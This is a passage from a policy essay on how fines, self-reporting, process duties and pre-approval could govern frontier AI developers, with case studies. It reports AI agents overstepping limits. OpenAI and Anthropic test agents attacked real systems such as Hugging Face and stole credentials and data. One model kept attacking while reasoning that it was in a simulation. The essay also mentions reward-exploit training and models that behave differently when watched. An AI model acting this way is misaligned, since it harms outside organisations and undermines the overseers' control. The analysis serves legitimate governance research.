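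Anthropic concluded in July that the incidents were "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software around a model that lets it act. In this account, the models attacked real systems mostly because people had wrongly told them that nothing was real. Anthropic listed precautions that could have helped, including checking for internet connections before the tests, watching the logs during them, and reviewing the transcripts more thoroughly.

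These precautions were neither expensive nor obscure, which points toward organizational incompetence. The work was also split between Anthropic, which wrote the instructions, and Irregular, which built the environment, so each could easily assume that the other had checked the connection.

#### The revised verdict

In September Anthropic changed its explanation. It had found a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed because the AI system doing the search overlooked a group of transcripts. The omission came to light in August, when staff were collecting records for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other incidents of similar or greater severity.

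After studying the first three incidents in more depth, Anthropic concluded that its models were partly at fault. It described two problems: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, and recklessness, in which it keeps pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. One model, Claude Mythos 5, repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. When researchers reran parts of its test with clearer evidence that the systems were real, it mostly kept attacking and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

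Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs when its main evidence was the models' own statements. It still thinks the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. Both the missing isolation and the models' behavior contributed to the incidents.

Anthropic also admitted that its pre-release audits had not led it to expect misalignment this severe. It had seen milder forms of both problems and described some of them in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models. But it had never run a hacking test in which the clues conflicted about whether the setting was real or simulated and the model could not succeed using only the permitted systems.

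Anthropic could not find a single cause in its training. In its simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, newer models took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. The company has added tests for these behaviors but expects that other gaps remain. METR agreed to investigate independently for an initial eight weeks, which the two organizations can extend.

The change in Anthropic's verdict shows why regulators should be wary of relying on a company's first explanation. An official classifying the incidents on 30 July could reasonably have called them a contractor's configuration error and recommended better checklists. Six weeks later, the same official would also have had to ask why a released model kept attacking systems despite having evidence that they were real.

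The mistake in the July verdict favored Anthropic, because customers worry less about a badly configured test than about a reckless model. An investigator looking for signs of a calculating firm might notice this. But Anthropic publicly corrected the mistake and published the worst transcript, which a firm that cared only about appearances would have had little reason to do.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

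OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February. Sam Altman said it was the first model to reach the "high" level of cybersecurity risk in the company's safety framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, then accused OpenAI of breaking that framework.

OpenAI's framework requires models with high cybersecurity risk to have safeguards meant to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI released such a model without these safeguards. If the allegation is true, OpenAI may have violated California's SB 53, which had taken effect in January.

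OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said the safeguards were necessary only for a model that combined high cybersecurity risk with "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for long periods. The company considered the framework's wording ambiguous and had explained its interpretation in the safety report it released with the model. It said its tests and its internal Safety Advisory Group had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex.

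Critics rejected both parts of this answer. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, wrote that the framework did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove that the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks independently. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on indirect tests.

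The state Attorney General's office said it was committed to enforcing the law but would not confirm or deny an investigation. California sued OpenAI nine months later over the attack on Hugging Face. The attack involved later models, so it does not settle whether GPT-5.3-Codex needed the safeguards.

OpenAI's case is weaker on process than on substance. A company that finds an ambiguity in its own safety rule can clarify it before having to apply the rule. OpenAI published its clarification with the model, when the interpretation that allowed the release also helped it compete in AI coding. Outsiders can't tell from this whether managers chose that interpretation because it was convenient or had always understood the rule that way. Older drafts of the framework, or emails about what the rule was meant to require, might settle the question.

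The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little. The dispute also shows a weakness in letting companies write their own rules, since a company with an unclear rule may be able to defend conduct that a clear rule would have forbidden.

### Which type of firm each case resembles

The types fit individual decisions better than whole companies. For example, OpenAI's reported emails seem to fit a different type from its handling of alerts, even though both preceded the same attack.

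| Decision or failure | Closest type | Evidence for this | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI executives' reported reply to two worried employees | Amoral calculator | They reportedly chose speed after a direct warning. | Nothing published shows that they thought an attack was likely or compared costs with penalties. |
| OpenAI's handling of alerts from May to July | Organizationally incompetent firm | Two groups of staff saw the message board, but the leaders responsible for incidents did not know about it. | Restarting the tests quickly saved time, and responders already knew of a serious break-in. |
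| OpenAI's training, which sometimes rewarded exploits | Well-meaning firm facing a suspected hazard | The company found the pattern only after the attack. | It had studied reward hacking for years and could have searched sooner. |
| The internet connection in Anthropic's tests | Organizationally incompetent firm | Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about it, and a simple check could have found it. | Running tests without close monitoring also saved money. |
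| The recklessness of Anthropic's models | Well-meaning firm facing a partly unknown hazard | Audits before release gave no warning of its severity. | Anthropic had already seen milder forms. |
| OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex | Amoral calculator, or no breach at all | The company's reading of its own rule allowed it to release a competitive product at once. | It published its reading and says it completed its usual tests and reviews. |

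None of these is a proven willful violation. The two rows that mention an amoral calculator depend on a newspaper's account of private emails and on a disputed reading of a document. No row describes a hazard that nobody had imagined, either, because OpenAI and Anthropic had both seen milder forms of the behavior that surprised them.

This sample probably makes disorganization look more common than it is. Most of what is known about Anthropic's incidents and the attack on Hugging Face comes from the companies themselves. A company is more likely to disclose a missed alert than an email in which a manager accepted a danger to save time. The Times's report appeared a month after OpenAI's account and made the company look more calculating. A court could require OpenAI to hand over more internal messages, which may change how some of these decisions are classified.

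### Which decisions a larger penalty might have changed

The prospect of a larger fine for testing dangerous models without monitoring would have had the best chance of changing the executives' reported reply to their employees' emails. The executives had heard the warning, had time to think, and could have ordered more monitoring. Extending existing software to research tests would have cost some money and caused some delay, but OpenAI did it within weeks of the attack.

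On-call staff advised against stopping the test on 27 June. Suppose a three-day pause would have cost OpenAI $3 million and the staff saw a 1% chance of an attack on outsiders if the test continued. A penalty for causing such an attack would have to exceed $300 million to make the pause worth its cost to the company. If a law instead required developers to pause whenever they couldn't explain an alert, and regulators caught half of all breaches, a fine of just over $6 million would be enough.

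An engineer answering an alert on a Saturday is unlikely to calculate the company's expected fine. A penalty would have to influence managers, who could write a clear instruction in advance. OpenAI now has a rule that staff should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. It announced the rule in August, before California announced its investigation in September, so the attack and its publicity seem to have been enough to prompt it. A penalty might have prompted it a few months earlier.

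The restart on 7 July falls between these cases. Managers had a financial reason to resume testing, but they also thought they had fixed the problem. A larger fine for a second break-in might have persuaded them to wait, or they might have trusted their repairs and restarted anyway. A rule that barred them from resuming until they found out how the agents had coordinated would have addressed their misunderstanding.

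Anthropic or Irregular would probably have checked the internet connection if it had expected a fine for failing to do so. A small fine would have been enough, because checking whether a computer can reach the internet is easy. But the law would have had to make clear which company was responsible. If each company had thought the other would pay, even a large fine might have changed nothing. Anthropic now says it is approaching the repairs as if the responsibility were its own, and has set requirements for outside partners that test its models without the usual hacking safeguards.

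Anthropic could not have learned from a fine that its model would ignore evidence that its targets were real. It was already auditing its models before release and had strong reasons to want them to behave well. A larger penalty might have led it to run more tests, but its staff would still have had to think of testing for this behavior.

A larger penalty might have changed only the paperwork for GPT-5.3-Codex. Suppose California had a 40% chance of suing and, if it sued, a 50% chance of winning. At the current maximum fine of $1 million, the expected cost of one violation would be $200,000. If adding the safeguards would have delayed the release at a cost of $40 million, the maximum fine would have to exceed $200 million for adding them to be cheaper.

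But OpenAI could have avoided the fine by rewriting the disputed sentence before the release. If this had taken $50,000 of lawyers' time, it would have been worth doing even under the current penalty, and under any larger penalty it would still have been much cheaper than the safeguards. Johnston pointed out that SB 53 lets companies change their frameworks as needed. A company that openly weakened its framework might face criticism, but the fine would give it no reason to adopt the safeguards instead.

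Raising fines under existing law would have been less likely to change the decision to put speed ahead of monitoring. Unless OpenAI had promised such monitoring in its SB 53 framework, the executives could have rejected their employees' advice without breaking that part of the law. In that case, raising the maximum fine from $1 million to $1 billion would not have given them any more reason to follow the advice.

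## Whether the threat of sanctions brings hazards to light or hides them

A fine that would not change how a developer tests its models may still change what the developer tells outsiders about the results. If catastrophe is most likely to come from misunderstood dangers, this could matter more than any effect on whether developers follow the rules. A flaw that one company finds in its test environment may also exist in its rivals' environments, but they may not look for it until they hear about it. The threat of a penalty might push the company to disclose the flaw before someone else exposes it, but it might also persuade the company to say nothing or to stop looking for flaws.

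### When it pays a firm to report itself

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, extended Becker's model of deterrence to offenders who can confess. As before, the regulator catches a breach with probability *d* and imposes a fine of *F*. A firm that reports its own breach pays a different amount, *r*, and the regulator does not investigate it. A firm that cares only about its average result will report if

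*r* ≤ *d* × *F*

Suppose a developer has skipped a safety test that the law required. The fine is $100 million and the chance of getting caught is 20%, so staying silent costs the developer $20 million on average. It will confess if the fine for a reported breach is $20 million or less, but not if it would owe the full $100 million either way.

A discount of this size does not encourage breaches. A developer deciding whether to skip the test expects to pay $20 million with or without the discount, so it will skip the test only if that saves more than $20 million. The regulator also saves the cost of investigating firms that have confessed. Kaplow and Shavell add that an early report can limit the damage, for example by letting people clean up a toxic spill sooner.

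The discount a firm needs in order to report itself depends on how likely it is to get caught. At a 20% chance it needs 80% off the penalty, but at a 90% chance 10% off is enough. Kaplow and Shavell would therefore give a large discount to someone who confesses while the police have little evidence, and a small one to someone who waits until they have a lot. They thought real discounts were often too small. They also noted that some firms stay silent because they don't know they have anything to report. For example, a firm may not realize that one of its chemicals is a regulated toxic substance.

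The calculation changes if news of the breach would also cost the developer $50 million in lost customers and lawsuits. Even if the regulator waived the fine, disclosure would cost $50 million for certain, while silence would carry a 20% chance of losing $150 million, an expected cost of $30 million. The regulator could make silence more expensive than disclosure by raising the fine for hidden breaches above $200 million, or the chance of detection above one in three. A larger fine can therefore bring hazards to light, as long as it falls only on firms that hid them.

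A firm needs a larger discount on its fine to search for breaches than to report one it already knows about. Suppose, leaving aside the lost customers, that the developer sees a 10% chance that its old test records contain an unnoticed breach, and that searching them would cost $1 million. If it doesn't search, it expects to lose 10% of $20 million, or $2 million. If it searches and reports what it finds, it expects to pay $1 million plus 10% of the reduced fine. The search is worthwhile only if the reduced fine is $10 million or less, half of what would persuade a firm that already knew about its breach to report it.

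But a developer that could save $15 million by breaking the rule on purpose would have a financial incentive to do so, then confess and pay the reduced fine of $10 million. A regulator can prevent this by offering the deeper discount only for accidental breaches.

Reducing fines for developers that report their own violations gives them no incentive to disclose a hazard that breaks no rule. A developer that obeys every law and then discovers a dangerous ability in its model cannot be fined for hiding it unless the law prohibits hiding it.

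### How pilots report their own mistakes

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard, after its crew misunderstood when they could safely descend. A United crew had made nearly the same mistake in the same place six weeks earlier and survived, but the warning had not reached the TWA crew. The following April, the FAA set up a voluntary program for reporting hazards and mistakes.

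The FAA's circular on the current rules, *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), says reports go to NASA because people will report more freely if they can stay anonymous. NASA removes details that could identify the people involved, publishes what it learns and quickly passes on urgent warnings. The FAA promises not to ask for the reports or use them for enforcement, except when they concern crimes or accidents. NASA also bars its analysts from holding ongoing jobs with the FAA or the airlines.

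Each report form has a strip with the reporter's name on it. NASA stamps the strip with the time and sends it back without keeping a copy. If the FAA later hears about the mistake from someone else, such as an air traffic controller, it can still find that the pilot broke a rule. But it will not fine him or suspend his certificate if he can prove that he reported the mistake in time. A pilot who has made an honest mistake therefore has almost nothing to lose by filing a report.

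The waiver of penalties has several exclusions. It does not cover:

- deliberate violations
- crimes, accidents, or events that reveal a lack of qualification or competence
- people whom the FAA has found in violation of its rules within the previous five years
- reports filed more than 10 days after the person learned of the violation, or should have

NASA forwards reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names still attached, so the immunity mostly protects people who report near misses. A similar scheme for AI might cover a developer whose agent reached the internet and did nothing there, but probably not one whose agent broke into another company.

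Flying has become much safer since 1975, but aircraft, training and air traffic control have also improved, so it is hard to say how much anonymous incident reports contributed. Anonymity would also be harder to provide in AI. With the name removed, a pilot's report could have come from any of many thousands of pilots, but only a few companies train frontier models, so the details of a model's escape might identify the developer.

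### How companies report pollution violations

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has a similar policy for companies, called the audit policy. If a company finds, reports and fixes its own violation, the agency waives the "gravity-based" part of the penalty, which reflects the seriousness of the violation. The agency can still recover the money the company saved by breaking the rule. A company that found the violation by chance, instead of through an audit or a compliance system, can get 75% off the gravity-based part.

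EPA also offers not to recommend criminal prosecution and not to ask routinely for companies' audit reports. Without the second promise, a company that audited itself might only be producing evidence for its own prosecution.

Under Kaplow and Shavell's rule, a 75% discount on the fine gives a firm reason to confess only if it thinks it has at least a 25% chance of getting caught. Raising the fine would not change that threshold, because it would increase what the firm pays if it confesses and what it can expect to pay if it stays silent by the same proportion.

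The conditions in EPA (2021) include finding the violation before the government or a private plaintiff does, and preventing it from happening again. Repeat violations generally don't qualify, nor do violations that caused serious harm or may have put people in imminent danger. A company has 21 days to report from when any employee has an objectively reasonable basis for believing that a violation may have occurred, so managers can't gain time by staying uninformed.

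In their 2008 working paper *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short studied whether companies that disclosed violations had earned leniency. On average, facilities that committed to police themselves later had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution. The evidence of improvement was strong for facilities with clean records, but there was no such evidence for those with more troubled records.

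In the 2011 published version of their study, Toffel and Short found that firms that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves improved both their compliance and their environmental performance. They concluded that regulators had been right to go easier on these firms. But firms chose whether to disclose, and those already planning to improve may have been more willing to do so. Disclosure may therefore have been more a sign that a firm would improve than a cause of the improvement.

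Companies have also tended to use the policy more for paperwork violations than for serious emissions. That is discouraging for AI, where regulators most need to hear about serious problems.

### Whether the AI disclosures of 2026 were voluntary

Anthropic began searching its records two days after OpenAI announced the attack on Hugging Face, and published what it found a week later. By October the European Union was investigating both companies. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, cites a Euronews report that both had volunteered documents to the Commission's AI Office, which found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the first such requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. These requests covered security, outside evaluation, and how companies monitor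 the use of their models.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Stanciuc, the investigations could open in December or slip to January, and officials wanted to know whether the break-ins had affected any organizations in the EU.

Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act's research exemption covers these incidents, which happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

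The Act also mainly covers models on the EU market, and the OpenAI model that did most of the hacking was never meant for release. But the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* notes that GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also involved, came out on 9 July, shortly before the agents broke into Hugging Face. It argues that Sol's involvement could bring the whole incident within the Act's reporting duty.

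#### The case that punishment would teach silence

The victims that Anthropic had reached by late July had not noticed the break-ins. Anthropic might therefore have kept the break-ins secret for a long time, or never have found them if it had not searched its records. If disclosing them leads to a formal investigation and perhaps a fine, another developer's lawyers may advise against searching. That developer could simply leave its records unread, without having to hide or destroy anything.

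A developer that stays ignorant in this way also leaves its victims exposed. The victims can't fix the vulnerability an agent exploited or change the passwords it stole, because they don't know anything happened.

The Commission could investigate without having this effect if it visibly credited Anthropic for its search when deciding whether to fine the company and how much. An investigation may also be the only way to learn more, because the AI Office did not think the documents the companies volunteered were enough.

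#### The case that exposure came first

The order of events suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed because an outsider had caught one of them. KQED reports that Hugging Face detected the attack and stopped it without help, days before OpenAI linked the attack to its own tests. Anthropic's search came later. If Hugging Face had not noticed the attack, OpenAI and Anthropic might still be unaware of what their agents had done.

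By Kaplow and Shavell's reasoning, OpenAI's disclosure deserved little leniency. Hugging Face was already investigating the attack, so OpenAI had good reason to expect that someone would trace it to OpenAI. Anthropic was less likely to be exposed, but reporters and regulators were likely to ask every major developer about similar incidents.

OpenAI's handling of an earlier incident also weakens the case for trusting companies to report incidents. In May, its agents flooded a registry of software written in Ruby with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' passwords and other credentials. The Institute for Law & AI says OpenAI did not report this to the AI Office, although it later reported the attack on Hugging Face.

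Fear of punishment is only one possible reason for not reporting the incident. The Act requires companies to report "serious harm to property", which seems to mean physical property. The Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches, but the guidelines are not binding. A company could honestly conclude that it had no duty to report the incident, or choose that interpretation because it was convenient.

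The American schemes for pilots and polluters offer a way to compare the two companies' disclosures, although neither scheme applies to AI.

| Condition for leniency | OpenAI and the attack on Hugging Face | Anthropic's first three incidents |
|---|---|---|
| The firm found the problem before outsiders did | No. Hugging Face detected the attack first. | Probably. The victims it had reached were unaware. |
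| It reported promptly | Yes for the attack itself. No if the clock started when staff saw agents reaching the internet in May. | Yes, within a week of finding them. |
| The breach was accidental | Disputed. Nobody intended the attack, but executives had reportedly rejected a warning about monitoring. | Apparently. Neither Anthropic nor its contractor knew that the test machines were online. |
| Nobody suffered serious harm | Doubtful. Agents broke into a real company's systems. | Doubtful. In one case, a model took real data. |

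Anthropic has the stronger claim to leniency, but the last condition could disqualify both companies. A regulator could still treat them differently, because leniency for Anthropic would encourage other developers to search their records, whereas OpenAI would mostly be rewarded for admitting something that was about to come out.

### The subpoena dispute in California

California can also compel a company to disclose information. At the end of September, the California Department of Justice announced a subpoena of OpenAI in *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* reports that OpenAI was revealing more rogue activity by its agents at the time. Pressure from investigators may have prompted these disclosures, or OpenAI's own searches may have been finding more.

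In its November lawsuit, quoted by the reporter Johnson, the state alleges that OpenAI withheld details of "the full universe of incidents known to the company". The state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", the company's own blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. No court has ruled on these allegations.

According to the complaint, OpenAI did admit to the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times. That admission then appeared in a lawsuit against the company. A lawyer for another developer could reasonably conclude that it is safer to give investigators as little information as possible.

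Leniency toward companies that withhold evidence would encourage them to hide hazards. A company that receives a subpoena has a legal duty to answer it, and a penalty for withholding evidence discourages concealment without discouraging disclosure. California could reasonably be lenient about hazards a developer reveals while punishing it harshly for hiding others.

Investigators can also discourage employees from speaking up inside their own company. The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* describes a subpoena for the names of all staff who raised a safety concern. Alabama has an obvious reason to ask, because those people know what managers heard and when. But an engineer who expects to end up on a state's list may mention a worry over lunch instead of putting it in an email. The subpoena stemmed from a letter in which 15 state attorneys general asked OpenAI to protect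 whistleblowers from retaliation.

### Confidential reports under SB 53

California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services but exempts the reports from the state's public records law. The public gets only a combined yearly summary. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the state may share the reports with the Governor, the Legislature, the federal government and appropriate state agencies.

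Keeping incident reports secret could do more than SB 53's fines to persuade a developer to report. Suppose publicity about an incident would cost the developer $50 million, and getting caught hiding it would add SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million. If reports were public, the developer would report only if it thought exposure was at least 98% likely, even if it owed no fine for a reported incident. If its report stays secret, reporting costs almost nothing, while silence costs $10.2 million on average at a 20% chance of detection, so the developer reports.

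However, SB 53 promises confidentiality but not leniency. The Attorney General, the only official who can sue under the law, is also one of the officials who may pass the reports on. Pilots have more protection, since NASA can't fine anyone and the FAA normally can't see who reported. The developer in the example would still report if it thought the chance of its report leading to a lawsuit and bad publicity was below 20%, but it might put the chance higher after watching California sue OpenAI.

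Confidentiality also keeps useful warnings from people who could act on them. The law does not let the state share an incident report with other developers, even if their systems have the same flaw. The reports may also contain little worth sharing, because a developer need only give the date of the incident, the reason the law covers it, whether the model was in use inside the company, and a "short and plain" description.

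The institute recommends that the state send confidential alerts to developers with the same weakness and publish anonymized findings, much as NASA does. The state would also require developers to keep reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, so that they can't avoid the reporting duty by failing to look.

### Safe harbors

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a safe harbor for outside auditors and safety researchers, which would protect them from legal consequences if they meet certain conditions. A developer might sue an auditor who publishes an honest but damaging report. Researchers who try to make a model misbehave can violate its terms of use, and may lose their accounts or face legal threats. These risks may deter the people best placed to find hazards from looking for them.

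The proposal would protect researchers from lawsuits and account suspensions if they test in good faith, under rules they have disclosed, and responsibly report what they find. It would not protect anyone who takes or misuses sensitive information, or whose conduct would break other laws. If someone challenged them, researchers would have to show that they met the conditions. Brundage and colleagues also want to avoid cases where neither the developer nor the auditor is liable for harm that falls within an audit's scope. Developers could offer much of this protection in their own contracts without waiting for a law.

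The safe harbor does not cover developers that report their own breaches, but it could still make them more likely to confess. If outside researchers raised the chance of detection from 20% to 50%, the developer facing the $100 million fine would confess for a reduced fine of up to $50 million, rather than up to $20 million. Brundage and colleagues suggest that whistleblower bounties could help reveal what a company has left out of an audit, which would raise the chance of detection further.

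Brundage and colleagues are more cautious about proposals to shield developers themselves from liability in return for submitting to audits. They warn that a broad shield in exchange for a shallow audit would leave almost everyone worse off. They think the case for a shield is strongest when a user deliberately misuses a model in a way that even the best precautions could not plausibly have prevented.

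The Institute for Law & AI is more open to protecting developers that report incidents, and suggests that Europe could shield them from sanctions, as aviation does. In a milder version, the AI Office would presume that a developer that reports all its incidents is acting in good faith, and would focus on monitoring it rather than punishing it. But to know whether a developer had reported everything, the office would need some way to find out about unreported incidents.

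## Duties and powers that do not depend on a willful breach

A regulator that can't rely on developers to report hazards can require them to look for hazards. It can also forbid them to train or release a model until they show that it is safe, or order them to stop work. A court or legislature can make them pay for harm whether or not anyone was at fault. None of these tools requires proof that someone knowingly broke a rule, so they might work on developers that are disorganized or mistaken as well as those that break rules for gain.

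### Duties to look for hazards

A safety rule might require a chemical plant to install a particular valve, or it might limit how much gas the plant can leak. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) describes another approach, in which the rule requires the plant to work out what could go wrong, write a plan to prevent it, and often follow that plan. Such a rule imposes a process duty, meaning a legal duty to look for, document and manage hazards. A firm that doesn't look for hazards has broken the law even if nobody gets hurt and nobody at the firm knew of a danger.

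US regulators adopted process duties for chemical safety after a 1984 accident at a plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people. Firms that handle dangerous chemicals must analyze how each process could fail, write operating procedures and audit their compliance every three years. Meat and fish processors must similarly find each step at which they could control contamination, set a limit for it, and keep records showing that they stayed within the limit.

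Coglianese and Lazer argued that process duties make the most sense when harm is hard to measure and firms differ so much, or change so fast, that no single precaution suits them all. Frontier AI mostly fits this description, because catastrophes are too rare to measure and the technology changes within months, although the few developers resemble one another.

In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) apply the idea to AI. They compare fixed rules to road guardrails, which help only if somebody knows where the road goes. They would instead have developers document what a model is for, list the ways it could fail, try to make it misbehave, and keep checking it after release. Regulators or outside auditors could inspect the records.

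Coglianese and Crum give the example of a self-driving car that killed a woman crossing a dark road in Arizona in 2018. The car's software detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but failed to identify her as a pedestrian. They suggest that an outside reviewer of the company's plan might have asked for more testing at night. The reviewer could have asked for this without knowing about the flaw, because cars drive in the dark.

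Process duties can therefore make a firm investigate suspected hazards that it might otherwise prefer to leave alone. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, point out that a firm that barely monitors its AI can plausibly claim ignorance, while one that monitors closely produces evidence against itself. If failing to monitor is itself a breach, ignorance no longer protects the firm. A process duty can also help a disorganized firm, because somebody there has to take responsibility for looking for hazards.

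#### How large the penalty for not looking must be

In Coglianese and Lazer's model, a firm first decides whether to look for problems and then whether to act on what it finds. If the law requires the firm to fix every problem it finds, the firm has less reason to look.

Suppose a developer sees a 5% chance that a hazard is real, and an inquiry would cost $50 million. If the law would then require a $200 million precaution, the developer expects to spend $50 million plus 5% of $200 million, or $60 million. But if the only remedy were to give up a release worth $10 billion, looking would cost it $550 million on average. At a 20% chance of detection, the fine for not looking would have to exceed $300 million if the precaution were enough, and $2.75 billion if the developer would have to give up the release. (These figures leave out what the developer itself would gain by avoiding a catastrophe.)

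A milder law requires only the search. Massachusetts requires firms that use large amounts of toxic chemicals to plan how to use less, but not to carry out their plans. In one survey that Coglianese and Lazer cite, about 80% of facilities had carried out at least some of the projects they identified. Many such projects probably saved money. A developer that finds it should cancel a profitable release has much less reason to do so voluntarily.

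Coglianese and Crum cite evidence that process duties can reduce harm. Toxic air pollution fell in states that required planning, and foodborne illness fell after the food safety rules. They add that good results are "never guaranteed".

#### The Nimrod safety case

A firm can also conduct a search without seriously trying to find anything. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance plane caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people aboard. Leaking or overflowing fuel had touched a very hot pipe. Since 2002, British rules had required every military aircraft to have a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

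Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review*. Its executive summary, reproduced in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, concludes that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and saved the plane. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". The fire hazard was among them. BAE deliberately didn't tell its customer how much it had left unfinished. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved the work without reading any of BAE's reports. A team at the Ministry of Defence then rated the fire hazard "Tolerable".

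The people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years. They kept this view even after a duct ruptured on another Nimrod in 2004, while the safety case was still in progress. NASA's managers had also taken reassurance from earlier shuttle flights.

Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, called the Nimrod safety case "paper safety". The manufacturer took four years to produce it and charged several hundred thousand pounds, but hardly anyone who flew or maintained the planes knew it existed. Haddon-Cave thought that people writing safety cases often set out to prove that equipment was safe instead of asking what might make it unsafe, and that auditors checked procedure more than substance.

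A fine for having no safety case would not have helped, because the Nimrod had one. The safety case was bad, and all three types of failure seem to have contributed. BAE's silence about the open hazards looks like calculation, the ministry's decision to put a fairly junior person in charge looks like disorganization, and the belief that the plane was safe anyway was a misjudgment.

Haddon-Cave still called safety cases "invaluable". He wanted to rename them "Risk Cases", keep them short, and have the people who fly and maintain the aircraft help write them. For an AI developer, this might mean involving the engineers who read agents' logs every day instead of leaving the document to lawyers and consultants.

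Inspectors may struggle to tell whether a firm has really searched for hazards. Coglianese and Lazer describe American meat inspectors who were present at every plant but could judge only whether the plant followed its plan, not whether the plan was any good. Officials at the two largest inspection offices said it could take up to five more years to review every plan. Firms also had little reason to list hazards that an inspector was unlikely to notice.

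Because there are few frontier developers, an AI regulator would lack expertise more than time. It could start by asking each developer what unwelcome results its searches had produced and what it had changed in response. It could also plant ten known flaws in a test environment and count how many the developer found. A developer that found only six would probably be missing real flaws too. This test would cover only the kinds of flaw the regulator already knew about.

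Reed and colleagues see a related danger in the EU's AI Act. They argue that it specifies governance processes in such detail that compliance tends to become box-ticking. Coglianese and Lazer also described the opposite problem, that inspectors can't enforce a rule consistently if it is too vague. California's SB 53 leans toward vagueness because it sets no minimum standard for safety frameworks.

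### Approval before training or release

An inspector may discover that a safety case is empty only after the dangerous work has begun. A regulator could instead forbid a developer to train or release a powerful model until it accepts the developer's safety case. The developer's plan to do this work would trigger the requirement, and nobody would have to show that the developer had done anything wrong.

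*Taking control* (2023) proposed such a rule for any AI development above a certain amount of computing power. Under one version, described in *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024), regulators would list the main risks and set a limit for each, and the developer would have to show that its activities stayed below those limits. The paper's illustrative limits are 1 in 100,000 for biological weapons and for widespread loss of control, and 1 in 1,000 for a severe economic shock. A real rule would also have to say whether the limits applied to each model or to each year.

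The idea comes from older industries. For example, designers of nuclear reactors must show that they expect serious damage to the reactor core less than once in 10,000 years.

Wasil and colleagues describe three kinds of technical evidence: how the model behaves, what happens inside it, and how the developer trained it. In one possible test, the developer would receive 100 models that gave identical answers to a set of questions. An unknown number of them would follow instructions only when there were signs that someone was watching. To pass, the developer would have to identify these by examining the models' internal workings. Wasil and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that research on models' internal workings could not yet add much to a safety case. They would also consider the developer's security, its safety culture and its ability to respond to an emergency.

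#### Why doubt counts against the developer

An approval rule reverses the effect of uncertainty. In the earlier example, a hazard would create a 3% chance of catastrophe if it were real, and a developer that thought it had only a 5% chance of being real would not pay $200 million for a precaution. But the overall chance of catastrophe would still be 0.15%, which is 150 times the limit of 1 in 100,000. To get approval, the developer would have to show that the hazard had less than about a 1 in 3,000 chance of being real, or find a precaution that worked.

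The application requirement gives a developer a strong reason to investigate a suspected hazard. It also stops a calculating developer from treating a fine as a cost of doing business, unless it is willing to deceive the regulator or break the law openly. A disorganized developer that lost its test results could not complete its application.

The standard may be too high for anyone to meet by testing alone. To be 95% confident that a model fails less than once in 100,000 attempts, a developer would need about 300,000 attempts without a failure. The attempts would have to be independent and resemble real use, but models can increasingly distinguish tests from real use. If no developer could meet the standard, the approval rule would amount to a ban.

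Some developers' own statements suggest they were far from meeting such a standard. Wasil and colleagues note that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had put the chance of a civilization-scale catastrophe from AI at about 10–25%. That is at least 10,000 times the limit Wasil and colleagues proposed, although his estimate covered AI in general rather than one model.

#### Regulators who know no more than the developer

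Approval adds little if the regulator has to accept the developer's account of the danger. The FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX without knowing how powerful Boeing had made the plane's flight-control software. An agency regulating AI could depend even more heavily on the developer, which would own the model, run most of the tests and employ many of the people who knew how to interpret the results.

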